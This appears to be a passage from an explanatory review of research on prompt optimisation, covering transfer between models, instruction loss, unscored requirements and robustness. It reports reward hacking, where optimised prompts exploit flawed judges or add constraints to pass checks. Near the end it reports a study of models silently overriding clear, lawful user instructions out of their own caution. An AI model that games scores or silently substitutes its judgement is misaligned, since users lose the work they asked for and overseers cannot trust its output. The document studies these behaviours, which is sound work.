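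These guides offer much less evidence than a controlled experiment because they contain few figures for the effect of each change. Anthropic acknowledges that advice for one of its models may not apply to another. It has nine separate guides for recent models and tells developers to retest any technique described for a particular model. For example, it offers a long instruction against excessive formatting, but warns that this can remove needed structure on Claude Fable 5.1 because that model already formats less.

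### Do optimised prompts carry over?

An optimised prompt contains choices that raised one model's score. Those choices may be useful instructions for the task, or they may correct a tendency that other models don't have. Testing the prompt on another model is one way to find out which.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six prompt optimisers on eight models, using puzzles from the website Lichess. Each prompt gives a model the position and a list of legal moves, and a puzzle counts as solved only if the model picks the right move at every step. They started with a one-sentence instruction to find the best move, and used 559 puzzles for training and another 559 for testing. Four of the eight models improved significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%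 of puzzles solved.

They then took the best prompt from each of seven models and tested it unchanged on the seven other models. Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised the new model's average accuracy, 16 lowered it, and two made no difference. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered accuracy on five of the other seven.

By contrast, the prompt from Jev 1.13 helped all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, even though Jev is weak at chess, with an original score of 7.3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6% with Jev's prompt, compared with 14.5% originally and 16.3% with the best prompt from its own optimisation. Of the 42 combinations that didn't use Jev's prompt, only 24 showed a gain.

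Jev's design may explain this. It chooses from the legal moves instead of writing text, so it can't make a formatting error or an illegal move. A prompt could raise its score only by helping it choose better moves, which is more likely to help other models too. By contrast, the best method for Flash Lite produced prompts made up mostly of examples, which may have suited that model in particular. This explanation is a guess, since Lesort and colleagues did not test which parts of the prompts carried over.

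Their results may slightly overstate how well prompts transfer. They chose the prompts by their scores on the test puzzles, then tested the other models on the same puzzles, so a prompt that happened to suit those puzzles had an advantage. They also tried the optimised prompts for three models in short games against a chess engine. The average quality of the moves didn't improve significantly, so a prompt that helps a model solve puzzles may not help even that same model play games.

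*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found less transfer with GEPA on a test of whether one statement follows from another. When optimised system prompts were moved between 11 models, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points compared with each model's original prompt. Good transfer from model A to model B did not guarantee good transfer from B to A, so a developer can't assume that two similar models will work well with each other's prompts.

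Other results are more encouraging. GPT-4.1 mini gained 9 points from GEPA's prompt for Qwen3-8B, about three quarters of what it gained from a prompt optimised on GPT-4.1 mini itself. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used it with a smaller and a larger model from the same family. On a bracket-matching task, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 47.5% for Flash-lite and from 72.5% to 80% for Pro. A procedure for matching brackets is useful to any model that can carry it out, so prompts for this task should transfer more easily than most.

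Shortening a prompt for one model can make it less portable. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to what each of six models needed, then ran every shortened prompt on every model. One that worked for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on the other five, but Qwen-2.5-72B could use most of the prompts shortened for other models. This complicates the advice to start with the smallest prompt that works, because the smallest prompt for the current model may omit something its replacement needs.

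### Protecting the instructions that still work

Running an optimiser on the new model, starting from the old prompt, can damage the prompt. Most critics in this kind of search are given only the task model's errors, so they have no evidence about which instructions are responsible for its successes. A rewrite may delete one of these instructions while fixing something else. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, call this *instruction loss*.

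Their method, TRAS, adds a second critic. In each round, TRAS runs the prompt on a batch of examples and separates the right answers from the wrong ones. One critic uses the wrong answers to suggest changes, and the other uses the right answers to identify parts of the prompt that should stay. TRAS collects two versions of each kind of advice, combines them to reduce the effect of a single bad suggestion, and has a model rewrite the prompt using the combined advice.

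Davari and colleagues tested migration from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, both now old models. They compared the old optimised prompt with a default prompt, using an ordinary optimiser that learns only from errors, and then tried TRAS on the old prompt. These are GPT-4o's accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | Old prompt, unchanged | Old prompt, ordinary optimiser | Default prompt, ordinary optimiser | Old prompt, TRAS |
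|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging causes | 74.2 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 76.4 |
| Recognising shapes | 58.2 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 95.8 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 98.0 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 72.2 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 88.3 |
| Whether one text implies another | 80.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 87.5 |

The unchanged old prompt beat the unchanged default prompt on all five tasks, by 1.0 to 3.4 points, so some of the earlier work carried over. But the ordinary optimiser made the old prompt worse on three tasks. Starting again from the default prompt would have been better on four, although the difference was significant on only two.

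TRAS did best on every task. Adding only the critic that learns from successes produced 62% to 77% of TRAS's improvement over the ordinary optimiser, so preserving useful parts of the prompt seems to matter more than combining several pieces of advice. But every TRAS run in this comparison started from the old prompt, so the results don't prove that keeping the old model's instructions caused the improvement. TRAS may simply be a better optimiser, since it had also beaten the ordinary one on GPT-3.5-turbo, where there was no migration.

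An easier safeguard is to keep the unchanged prompt unless a new one scores higher on held-out examples. This would have prevented most of the loss on the three tasks where optimisation lowered the score.

### Why a soft prompt can't simply move

A text prompt can at least run on another model, since any language model accepts words. A soft prompt consists of vectors that make sense only with one model's weights. If the replacement model uses vectors of a different length, it can't accept the old ones at all.

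A soft prompt can fail on a new model even when its vectors are the right length, because each model learns its own arrangement of meanings. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) moved soft prompts directly between two older models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which both use vectors of 1,024 numbers. Accuracy on factual questions was 6.27% in one direction and 0.49% in the other.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Start Over*, study a recommendation system in which every user has a personal soft prompt of one vector. They use an *adapter*, a small network, to convert each old vector into one for the new model. To train the adapter, they convert a user's vector, have the new model predict that user's ratings or clicks, and adjust the adapter to reduce the error. The old vectors and the new model stay fixed. The trained adapter can also convert the vectors of users not included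 in the training.

They moved users' vectors from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. Retraining every vector for Amazon film and television ratings took 24 hours, while training the adapter on 2,000 selected users took about half an hour. When they trained it on all the users, the typical error was 0.914 stars, compared with 0.941 after full retraining and 1.235 with random vectors. (The measure is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.)

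Surprisingly, a converted vector beats one trained for the new model from the start. A likely reason is that the adapter has 88 million parameters and is trained on all users' ratings, while each retrained vector is trained on only one user's ratings, about 39 on average. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the adapter's training rather than from preserved preferences. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues would need to train the same adapter on random vectors.

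Training the adapter also requires access to the new model's internals, to calculate how changes in the adapter's output would affect the model's error. A company that moves from an open model to a commercial one available only through its provider usually lacks that access, and would have to replace its soft prompts with text.

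## What do optimised prompts break?

A prompt usually states several requirements, but an optimiser often receives a score for only one of them. A customer-service prompt might ask for a correct answer in JSON, with sources, and for no answer when the documents don't contain one. If the score covers only correctness, the search can keep a rewrite that makes the model worse at meeting the other requirements. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested how often this happens. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, though they did so in their own code repository rather than with an outside registry.

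### Requirements that nobody scored

The optimisers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad were run three times each on three tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the proposer model. The tasks were HotpotQA, which has questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, SQuAD 2.0, which has questions about a passage of text, and IFEval. On HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, the optimisers received only the *exact match* score, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

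For the two question sets, the initial prompt also stated requirements that did not affect the score:

- output a single JSON object and nothing else
- cite only paragraphs that appear in the supplied text (HotpotQA only)
- answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain enough information
- keep the answer to at most 20 words

A program checked each requirement on the test questions, some of which had no answer in the text. The measure is

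net regression = (new violations − repairs) ÷ number of test items

A *new violation* is an item that met the requirement under the initial prompt but breaks it under the optimised one. A *repair* is the reverse. *Net regression* is the number of new violations minus repairs, divided by the total number of items. For example, 120 new violations and 20 repairs among 450 items give a net regression of 100/450, or 22%. When Han and Kim ran the initial prompt twice, new violations appeared in at most 0.7% of items, so chance would explain very little of a 22% regression.

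These are the HotpotQA results, averaged over three runs per optimiser. The main experiment limited each output to 200 tokens, and Han and Kim later tested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024.

| Measure | Output limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Net regression in citations | 200 | – | 22.3% | 41.6% | 10.7% |
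| No readable JSON | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Net regression in citations | 1,024 | – | −3.6% | −3.3% | −2.2% |
| Reasoning before the JSON | 1,024 | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

Under the 200-token limit, the optimised prompts made the model much more accurate but apparently much worse at citing sources. Its answers also seemed to exceed the word limit more often and to state less often that a question had no answer. By the preregistered criterion, all three optimisers had reduced compliance with requirements that were not part of the score.

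But violations of different requirements rose and fell together from run to run, which suggested a common cause. Han and Kim found it in an unplanned analysis. The optimised prompts led the model to write out its reasoning first, and it often hit the limit before it reached the JSON. Han and Kim's rules counted an answer without readable JSON as a violation of every other requirement too, which accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations.

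With a limit of 1,024 tokens, every response contained readable JSON, and the damage to citations, abstention and answer length disappeared. MIPROv2's prompts went from the least accurate of the three to the most accurate.

Under the optimised prompt, the model still disobeyed the instruction to output only JSON. It had also done so in about 90% of responses under the initial prompt, but mostly by putting formatting marks around the JSON, which many programs can strip. A program that expects the output to start with JSON will fail if a paragraph of reasoning comes first, while one that searches the whole output can handle both. The exact match score came from a program that searches the whole output, so the score didn't reflect the problem unless the answer was missing altogether.

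Deleted instructions don't explain the regressions. The key phrase of each requirement was still in the optimised prompt in 61 of 63 cases, and 27 of those 61 regressed. The check only searched for the phrase, so it would miss a new sentence elsewhere in the prompt that contradicted the requirement. A developer who searches an optimised prompt for the old rules may find them all and still get different behaviour.

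The other two tasks showed little damage. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%, every answer contained readable JSON, and the model became slightly better at recognising unanswerable questions. IFEval measures instruction following directly. Its initial prompt, a single sentence telling the model to follow every instruction, scored 90.8%, and optimisation changed that by between −0.9 and +0.1 points. Dong and colleagues had also found that a general system prompt about following instructions did not make models more reliable.

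The study therefore doesn't support the broad fear that optimisation weakens any behaviour that the score doesn't measure. However, the study was small and used only one task model. Each search could call that model only 500 times and tried at most ten prompts, and Han and Kim estimate that they could have missed a net regression of less than about 15 points.

### Two safeguards that fell short

Han and Kim also tested two safeguards for the unscored requirements. A safeguard counted as successful if it at least halved the new violations and lowered the target score by no more than one point. Neither met both conditions on the question sets.

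One was a filter after the search, which accepted any of the three best prompts from each run that showed no net regression on any requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 candidates, so the initial prompt stayed and the whole accuracy gain was lost. The rule was too strict for validation sets of 150 to 200 items, where a single changed answer can cause a prompt to be rejected. In three runs, even the initial prompt failed when compared with an earlier run of the same prompt. The filter also ran under the 200-token limit, so it probably rejected prompts mainly because their answers were cut off.

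The other safeguard, applied during the search, gave a score of zero to any answer that broke a requirement and sent the violation to the proposer model as feedback. With GEPA, the share of HotpotQA responses that were strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74%, but exact match fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, valid JSON rose from 64% to 78% and exact match fell by 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its runs on the question sets. That prompt scored close to zero under the new rule because of its formatting marks, and Han and Kim could not determine why no other candidate replaced it.

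The loss of accuracy persisted with a 1,024-token limit, so cut-off answers were not the only cause. Writing out the reasoning probably helps with questions that combine several facts, and a strict JSON rule discourages it. Adding a reasoning field to the JSON might avoid this conflict, but the study did not test it.

A more elaborate selection rule may not help either. Yang and Li designed one that picks the simpler prompt when scores are close and rejects an optimised prompt that does worse than the original. It won 37 of 77 comparisons, while taking the prompt with the highest validation score won 47 (some were ties).

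### Prompts that copy the scoring rules

An optimiser can also raise the score without improving the work. Yang and Li deleted a section of style rules from the prompt GEPA wrote for their financial task, tested the prompt again, and found that the section accounted for about a quarter of GEPA's gain on gpt-6. GEPA's proposer model had written the rules from feedback on each part of the score. They required the summary to follow a format with two templates and the metrics to appear under set names, and included a warning that violations would lead to a scoring failure.

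Whether the added section on format is gaming the judge, as has been claimed, depends on what the developer wants. If the company needs summaries in that format, the section states a real requirement that the original prompt left out, but if the format matters only for the score, the gain is worthless. It isn't possible to tell which is true from the scores alone.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a clearer case. A judge model gave high marks to explanations that contained certain keywords, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of them. The marks rose although the boilerplate meant nothing. The judge also agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

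In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) deliberately gave GEPA flawed scores. In one task, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases, then criticise each link. The judge read the criticism before marking the chain, so a model that admitted no flaws got a higher mark. In another task, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint towards a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following it. GEPA's prompts generally raised the flawed score and lowered the answers' true quality.

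These prompts usually described the trick in plain words, so a reader could find it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the offending lines, and the answers improved, though the flawed score fell. This is an advantage over training the weights, which leaves no lines to delete. However, the researchers told the editing model which trick to look for. They had also told the proposer model to look for tricks, because it seemed to avoid suggesting any, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary search would produce them. Reading the prompt also may not reveal a bad habit that the task model already has, because the habit can appear without being mentioned there.

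### An easier request in place of the original

The largest gains on IFEval prompts come from a study that let the optimiser rewrite the user's request itself. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) collected 148 IFEval prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-4o passed 39.9% of them on a single try. The researchers tested TextGrad and their own method, PrefPO, which has a model compare two outputs and then rewrites the prompt behind the worse one. After each prompt was rewritten separately, the average pass rate was 92.7% with TextGrad and 91.5% with PrefPO. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the study chose the final version of each prompt by its pass rate on the same checks.

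Many of the rewrites passed the check by changing what the user had asked for. One original prompt required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's version required exactly 65. A model that is bad at counting can miss 65 by ten and still pass the check for 50. Other rewrites lowered a limit of 300 words to 200, or banned words that the user had not mentioned. Singhal and colleagues call it *prompt hacking* when a prompt passes the check more often by adding restrictions that the task doesn't require.

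Another request was for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with a set question. TextGrad turned it into a 4,002-character prompt that prohibits apostrophes, quotation marks, contractions and accented letters, and specifies "cafe" without its accent. The user would get a poem without contractions and not know why. The prompt passed every time, but so did PrefPO's 350-character version.

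A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's as hacked. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts. If it wrongly flags clean prompts at that rate and misses no hacked ones, the true rates are about 84% and 28%. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though no human checked the verdicts and the researchers had a stake in the comparison.

A careful person might also aim for 65 sentences to be sure of writing at least 50. But the resulting high pass rate is weak evidence of how well the model follows the original instruction, which may not have improved. The user also loses valid answers, such as one with 52 sentences.

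TextGrad's prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, counting every version it produced, and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long. Growth was smaller in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), where GEPA's final prompts were often about twice as long as the initial ones. When Singhal and colleagues told the proposer model to make minimal changes, the prompts grew to only 2.2 times their original length and the judge flagged 31% of them. However, the share that passed all 20 attempts fell from 82.4% to 75.7%.

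### Are optimised prompts fragile themselves?

An optimised prompt that works only with clean, typical input has replaced one kind of sensitivity with another. In *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded that existing optimisers produce fragile prompts. They altered the input text in nine ways, including typos, synonyms and paraphrases. On altered inputs for six classification tasks, prompts from an evolutionary optimiser called EvoPrompt averaged 50.4% with GPT-3.5, compared with 72.9% for handwritten prompts.

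Their own results on unaltered inputs undermine that conclusion. These are accuracies for GPT-4o-mini, in per cent:

| Prompt | Customer reviews, clean | Customer reviews, altered | Question types, clean | Question types, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 86.3 | 83.0 | 63.3 | 59.2 |
| EvoPrompt | 84.5 | 82.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 86.8 | 83.5 | 65.3 | 61.1 |

EvoPrompt's prompt for question types failed on clean input too, so its failure on changed input doesn't show that it was fragile. The prompt did not list the six permitted categories, and the search that produced it had used a different model, Alpaca-7B. On customer reviews, where EvoPrompt's prompt was sound, the changes lowered its score by 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the handwritten prompt.

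A later test gives better evidence that optimised prompts are fragile. Shim, Kim and colleagues (*POaaS*, 2026) ran three optimisers on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, then deleted 15% of the words in each test prompt or replaced them with unrelated ones. Without optimisation, the smaller model's average accuracy fell from 63.7% to 40.2% when words were missing, a loss of 23.5 points. With prompts from OPRO, one of the optimisers, it fell from 57.5% to 29.2%, a loss of 28.3 points. Across both models and both kinds of damage, accuracy fell 3 to 7 points more with optimised prompts than with plain ones.

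This result may not apply to other settings. The prompts that each small model had to write for itself lowered accuracy even on clean input. They also added thousands of tokens, and output was limited to 512 tokens, so cut-off answers may have contributed here as well. Shim and colleagues were promoting a rival method that makes small corrections to each request. Deleting words is also more than a surface change, since a mathematics problem may be impossible to solve once a number is missing.

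Neither study reworded the optimised instruction while keeping everything else the same. That would be the most direct test of whether optimisation made the model less sensitive to wording or only found a wording that happens to work.

### What to score before a repair counts

A repair's score should count an answer only if it meets every requirement in the original prompt and the receiving software can read it. Suppose a rewording cuts the share of answers with the right content from 90% to 60% but leaves every answer in the correct format. An optimised prompt restores the 90%, but a fifth of all answers now break the format, whether or not their content is right. Scored on content alone, the recovery share, meaning the fraction of the loss that the prompt restores, is 1. But only 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the answers are usable, so the recovery share should be (72 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.4.

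The test should use the same output limit and parser as the finished product. It should report cut-off answers separately, because one cut-off answer can look like four failures. It should also take its requirements from the original request. If the optimiser has changed "at least 50" to "exactly 65", a pass on the new prompt is little evidence that the model follows the old instruction.

The held-out examples need some variety:

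- requests where the right behaviour is different, such as questions with no answer in the documents
- several wordings of each user request, with a count of how many requests pass in all of them
- a few rewordings of the optimised prompt itself
- repeated runs of the original prompt, to measure how much the score changes by chance

Optimisation can make a prompt worse, so the original should remain a candidate, as with a change of model. In one comparison in *MAGE* (2026), the unoptimised prompt scored 62.4% on the test, the paper's own method scored 46.4% and GEPA's prompts scored 34.0%.

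An optimiser that runs for long enough can raise even a thorough score without improving the answers. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, therefore argues for evidence of quality that doesn't depend on the score being optimised. For a prompt, this could be as simple as having someone who knows the task read the new instructions and mark a sample of the answers without seeing their scores.

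## What does a successful repair show about the model, and can safety rest on it?

If a repaired prompt passes all of these checks and the model again follows an instruction it had stopped following, the model may have had the ability all along. Its weights never changed, so the old wording may have failed to elicit that ability.

The conclusion follows only if the new prompt didn't supply anything the model needed and lacked. A student who fails an exam and then passes it with a formula sheet can use the formulas, but may not have known them. Optimised prompts often give similar help, such as worked examples, rules drawn from feedback, or an instruction to reason first.

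### An assistant without tuning

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made the boldest use of this inference. They tried to turn base models, which have had no instruction tuning, into assistants with a prompt alone. Their prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and then gives three example requests with good answers. The answers address the question in a friendly way, set out numbered points and end with a summary. One responds to a request for revenge with sympathy, a warning and better suggestions.

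Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version. They had the chat version write answers, then gave the base model the same text up to each point and checked which token it ranked highest. The base model's first choice matched the chat version's token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat version's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Many of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to warnings and refusals. This supports the *superficial alignment hypothesis* that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it the style of an assistant.

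Judge models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety. These are the averages:

| Model | Base model, simple template | Base model, URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL closed 91% of the gap between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, and it did better than tuning on the other two models.

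The token comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. At each step, the base model was given the chat version's answer so far, so the comparison doesn't show whether the base model could produce a good answer on its own. In a 200-token answer, the two models' choices would still differ at about 45 tokens. Lin and colleagues found that the differences were largest near the start, where a single choice between "Sure" and "Sorry" can determine the rest of the answer.

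Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with two requests each, which GPT-4 grades out of 10:

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
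| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat tuning on the first answer for only two of nine models, both from families that Lin and colleagues had used. On the second answer it did worse than tuning for all nine, usually by a wide margin, probably partly because each of its examples stops after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

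They also found that URIAL's written rules made little difference to the score, while the examples improved first answers. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the first-answer score was 6.99 with the three examples and 6.94 with only their answers. It fell to 5.04 when each answer was paired with the wrong question, and to 4.13 with answers to quite different kinds of request. The model was apparently copying the look of a good answer more than learning a task.

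The best evidence in these experiments that the base model had a latent ability to follow instructions came from a test with no examples in the prompt. With URIAL's software settings, which always pick the most probable next token and penalise repetition, the base model scored 6.61 on its own and 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. Much of the ability was therefore present without the prompt. But the base model did well only with suitable settings, whereas the tuned version did about equally well with all of them. Tuning on single-turn examples also improved the model's answers in the second turn of a conversation, while examples in the prompt did not. So the base model could follow instructions only under narrow conditions, and tuning widened them.

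*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the related objection that studies like Lin and colleagues' don't measure how much of alignment is superficial. They show only that superficial methods can partly align a model.

### What else can a prompt supply?

A rewritten prompt can give the model information about what people prefer. For *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with about 14,000 requests, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They had ChatGPT compare the two answers and rewrite the request to ask for whatever made the preferred answer better. They then trained a small Llama-2 model on these rewrites so that it could rewrite any request before the task model receives it.

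GPT-4 judged the answers on four test sets. With the rewritten requests, GPT-3.5's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 22.0 percentage points. The margin was 10.1 points for GPT-4 and 8.8 for Claude 2. Much of GPT-4's average comes from one test set, where the margin was 28 points, compared with 2 to 6 on the others.

The task models' weights were fixed, but training had given the rewriter information about people's preferences. If a user asks for tips on sleeping and the rewriter changes this to a request for detailed tips with reasons, a fuller answer shows that the model can write one when told to, but not that it understood what the user wanted from the original request. Likewise, Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters beat the 70-billion version by 11.9 points when only the smaller model received rewritten requests, but this doesn't show that the smaller model is more capable.

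A prompt can also supply a fact about the situation. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a study of language models as auditors of clinical prediction networks, began with the system instruction "Answer the user's request." Many replies declined tasks that left a choice open. The researchers then changed only the system instruction, telling the model that it had one reply and nobody to ask, and that it should choose the most defensible option, name it and continue. Asking for clarification is sensible when someone can reply, and under the first instruction the model could not know that nobody would.

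The effect of letting a model reason first is harder to classify. GPT-5.2 followed fixed-phrase instructions far more often when it could reason first, with the same weights and no new facts. In one sense it already had the ability, but it needed more computation to use it, so the ability isn't available to a developer who can't afford the extra tokens.

Which prompt works better can also depend on how many answers the system samples. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) argues that optimising a prompt without regard to how the system samples its answers can lead to substantial misalignment. Suppose that with prompt A the model always succeeds on 60% of requests and never on the rest, and that with prompt B it succeeds half the time on every request. Prompt A does better if the system takes one answer. If the system draws three and a checker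 picks a good one, A still succeeds on 60% of requests, but B succeeds on 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

A researcher can test whether missing information explains a repair by adding the new prompt's extra information to the old wording. If the old prompt then works, the wording wasn't the problem. If it still fails, and the new wording works without the extra information, there is a much stronger case that the model already had the ability.

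### Why a failed repair proves little

When no new prompt works, the ability may be absent, or the search may have missed the right prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 more examples, each as an addition to the three in the URIAL prompt, and kept the best. Adding it raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, and adding two more raised the score to 7.81. Testing only the URIAL prompt would therefore have underestimated what the model could do with a prompt.

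A small search can easily miss a prompt that works. If one candidate prompt in twenty would work, and the candidates are independent, ten tries all fail 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and fifty tries all fail 8% of the time. Real candidates tend to resemble each other, which makes a miss more likely.

Some failures don't reflect a model's ability because no response could do what the prompt asks. The lists of Anand and Chattaraj, for example, include contradictory instructions. But instructions that seem contradictory may be compatible. In one example, they blame the instruction to output JSON for GPT-5-mini's failure to write entirely in lower case. Valid JSON can be all lower case, so a better prompt might have fixed that failure.

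### Familiar forms or missing details?

Brittleness has two different possible explanations. The model may follow instructions less reliably when their form differs from the forms it was trained on. Or the instruction may have left out necessary details, so the model had to fill them in, and a change of wording or version changed how it did so.

If a model fails because the prompt is unfamiliar, rewording it without adding information should be able to repair the failure. Some wordings that people find clear should also fail, as happened in Zhan and colleagues' test of exact word counts. If the model fails because the instruction left out a detail, stating that detail should help in almost any wording, and the failed answers should look like reasonable readings of the request.

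*SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate devices, comes close to separating the two. It tests nine models on the same tasks with eight styles of instruction. The colloquial style keeps every concrete requirement, while the implicit style leaves details unstated. Average performance declined with the colloquial style and fell sharply with the implicit one. The success rate of OpenAI's Astra was 36.3 percentage points lower with the implicit style than with the standard template. This was a relative drop of 44.7%, which implies that the rate fell from about 81% to 45%.

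So missing details lowered scores more than unfamiliar language did in this test, though both lowered them. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the scoring still requires the details that the implicit style left out, so a model that made a sensible guess could fail. Astra's accuracy in setting individual device properties fell by only 22.8 points, so it still got parts of these tasks right.

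Weaker models gain more from a rewritten list of instructions, perhaps because they depend more on familiar forms, or perhaps because they are worse at working out what a prompt doesn't state. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model works out the structure of the list by itself, which fits the second explanation. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the rewrite both reorganised the list and added priority notes.

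A better experiment would make those two changes separately. One version of the prompt would add the priority notes to the original list, and another would reorganise the list without the notes. A gain mainly from the notes would mean that weak models had been missing information, while a gain mainly from the reorganised list would mean that the form had been the obstacle. The experiment should also leave out impossible combinations and concentrate on pairs that a model could satisfy but often doesn't. About 12% of the pairs in Anand and Chattaraj's pool were impossible, such as exactly five bullet points together with a section on assumptions, which no response managed.

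### When the model understands and does something else

Both readings assume that a model would comply if it understood the request, but *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) suggests that this isn't always so. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as writing a staff policy or drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. A model could write what the user asked for, or suggest changes separately from the draft. If it weakened or altered the instruction without telling the user, AlShikh counted this as a *silent override*.

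| Model | Silent overrides |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% (62 of 145) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% (43 of 145) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% (109 of 1,885) |

These percentages count prompts without a complete result as if nothing had gone wrong. Without those prompts, the rates for the two Claude models are 46.3% and 35.8%.

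The differences between subjects suggest that the two Claude models overrode instructions because of judgement more than misreading. They overrode the instruction on 70.8% of legal requests, compared with 19.9% for the other models, and on 66.7% of sensitive staff matters, compared with 5.1%. In these areas, a cautious adviser might well want to soften a client's request. The two models are also among the most capable available, so they are unlikely to misread so many clear requests that weaker models interpret correctly.

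AlShikh also challenged the models about 65 of the overrides. In 75.4% of these conversations, the model's reply included an admission that it had substituted its own judgement. These admissions are poor evidence. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model may agree with an accusation because the user made it, and its account of an earlier answer is new text written afterwards.

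The author has a conflict of interest. AlShikh is the chief technology officer and a co-founder of Writer, according to a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review, and Writer sells its own language models to large companies, in competition with Anthropic. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but deciding whether a draft "weakens" an instruction takes judgement, so someone without a stake in the result should replicate it.

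Anthropic had already faced similar complaints about machine learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company denied sabotage and attributed the behaviour to overcaution. A spokesperson said that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, though it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. Breunig traces the distrust to an earlier model, Fable 5, whose documentation described safeguards that users wouldn't see and that might modify the prompt. Anthropic later backed down. When a model ignores an instruction, another possible explanation is therefore that it received a different prompt from the one the developer wrote.

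Models can also resist an instruction openly. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), some requests told the model to suppress its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did the task but objected to the instruction in 17 of 100 cases, and GPT-5 withheld what the user wanted in 16. Users can tell from either response that something is wrong, but a silent override leaves them with a contract or policy that looks finished even though the model did not follow their instruction.

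If a model overrides an instruction because of its own judgement, clearer wording should do little, while a reason or proof of authority might do more. A prompt could say that the legal department has approved the terms, or it could require the model to list every departure from the request. The second addition seems safer, because an optimiser that scores only compliance could produce prompts that claim approvals nobody gave. Those prompts would also suppress objections that the user needed to hear.

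### Safety that depends on the template

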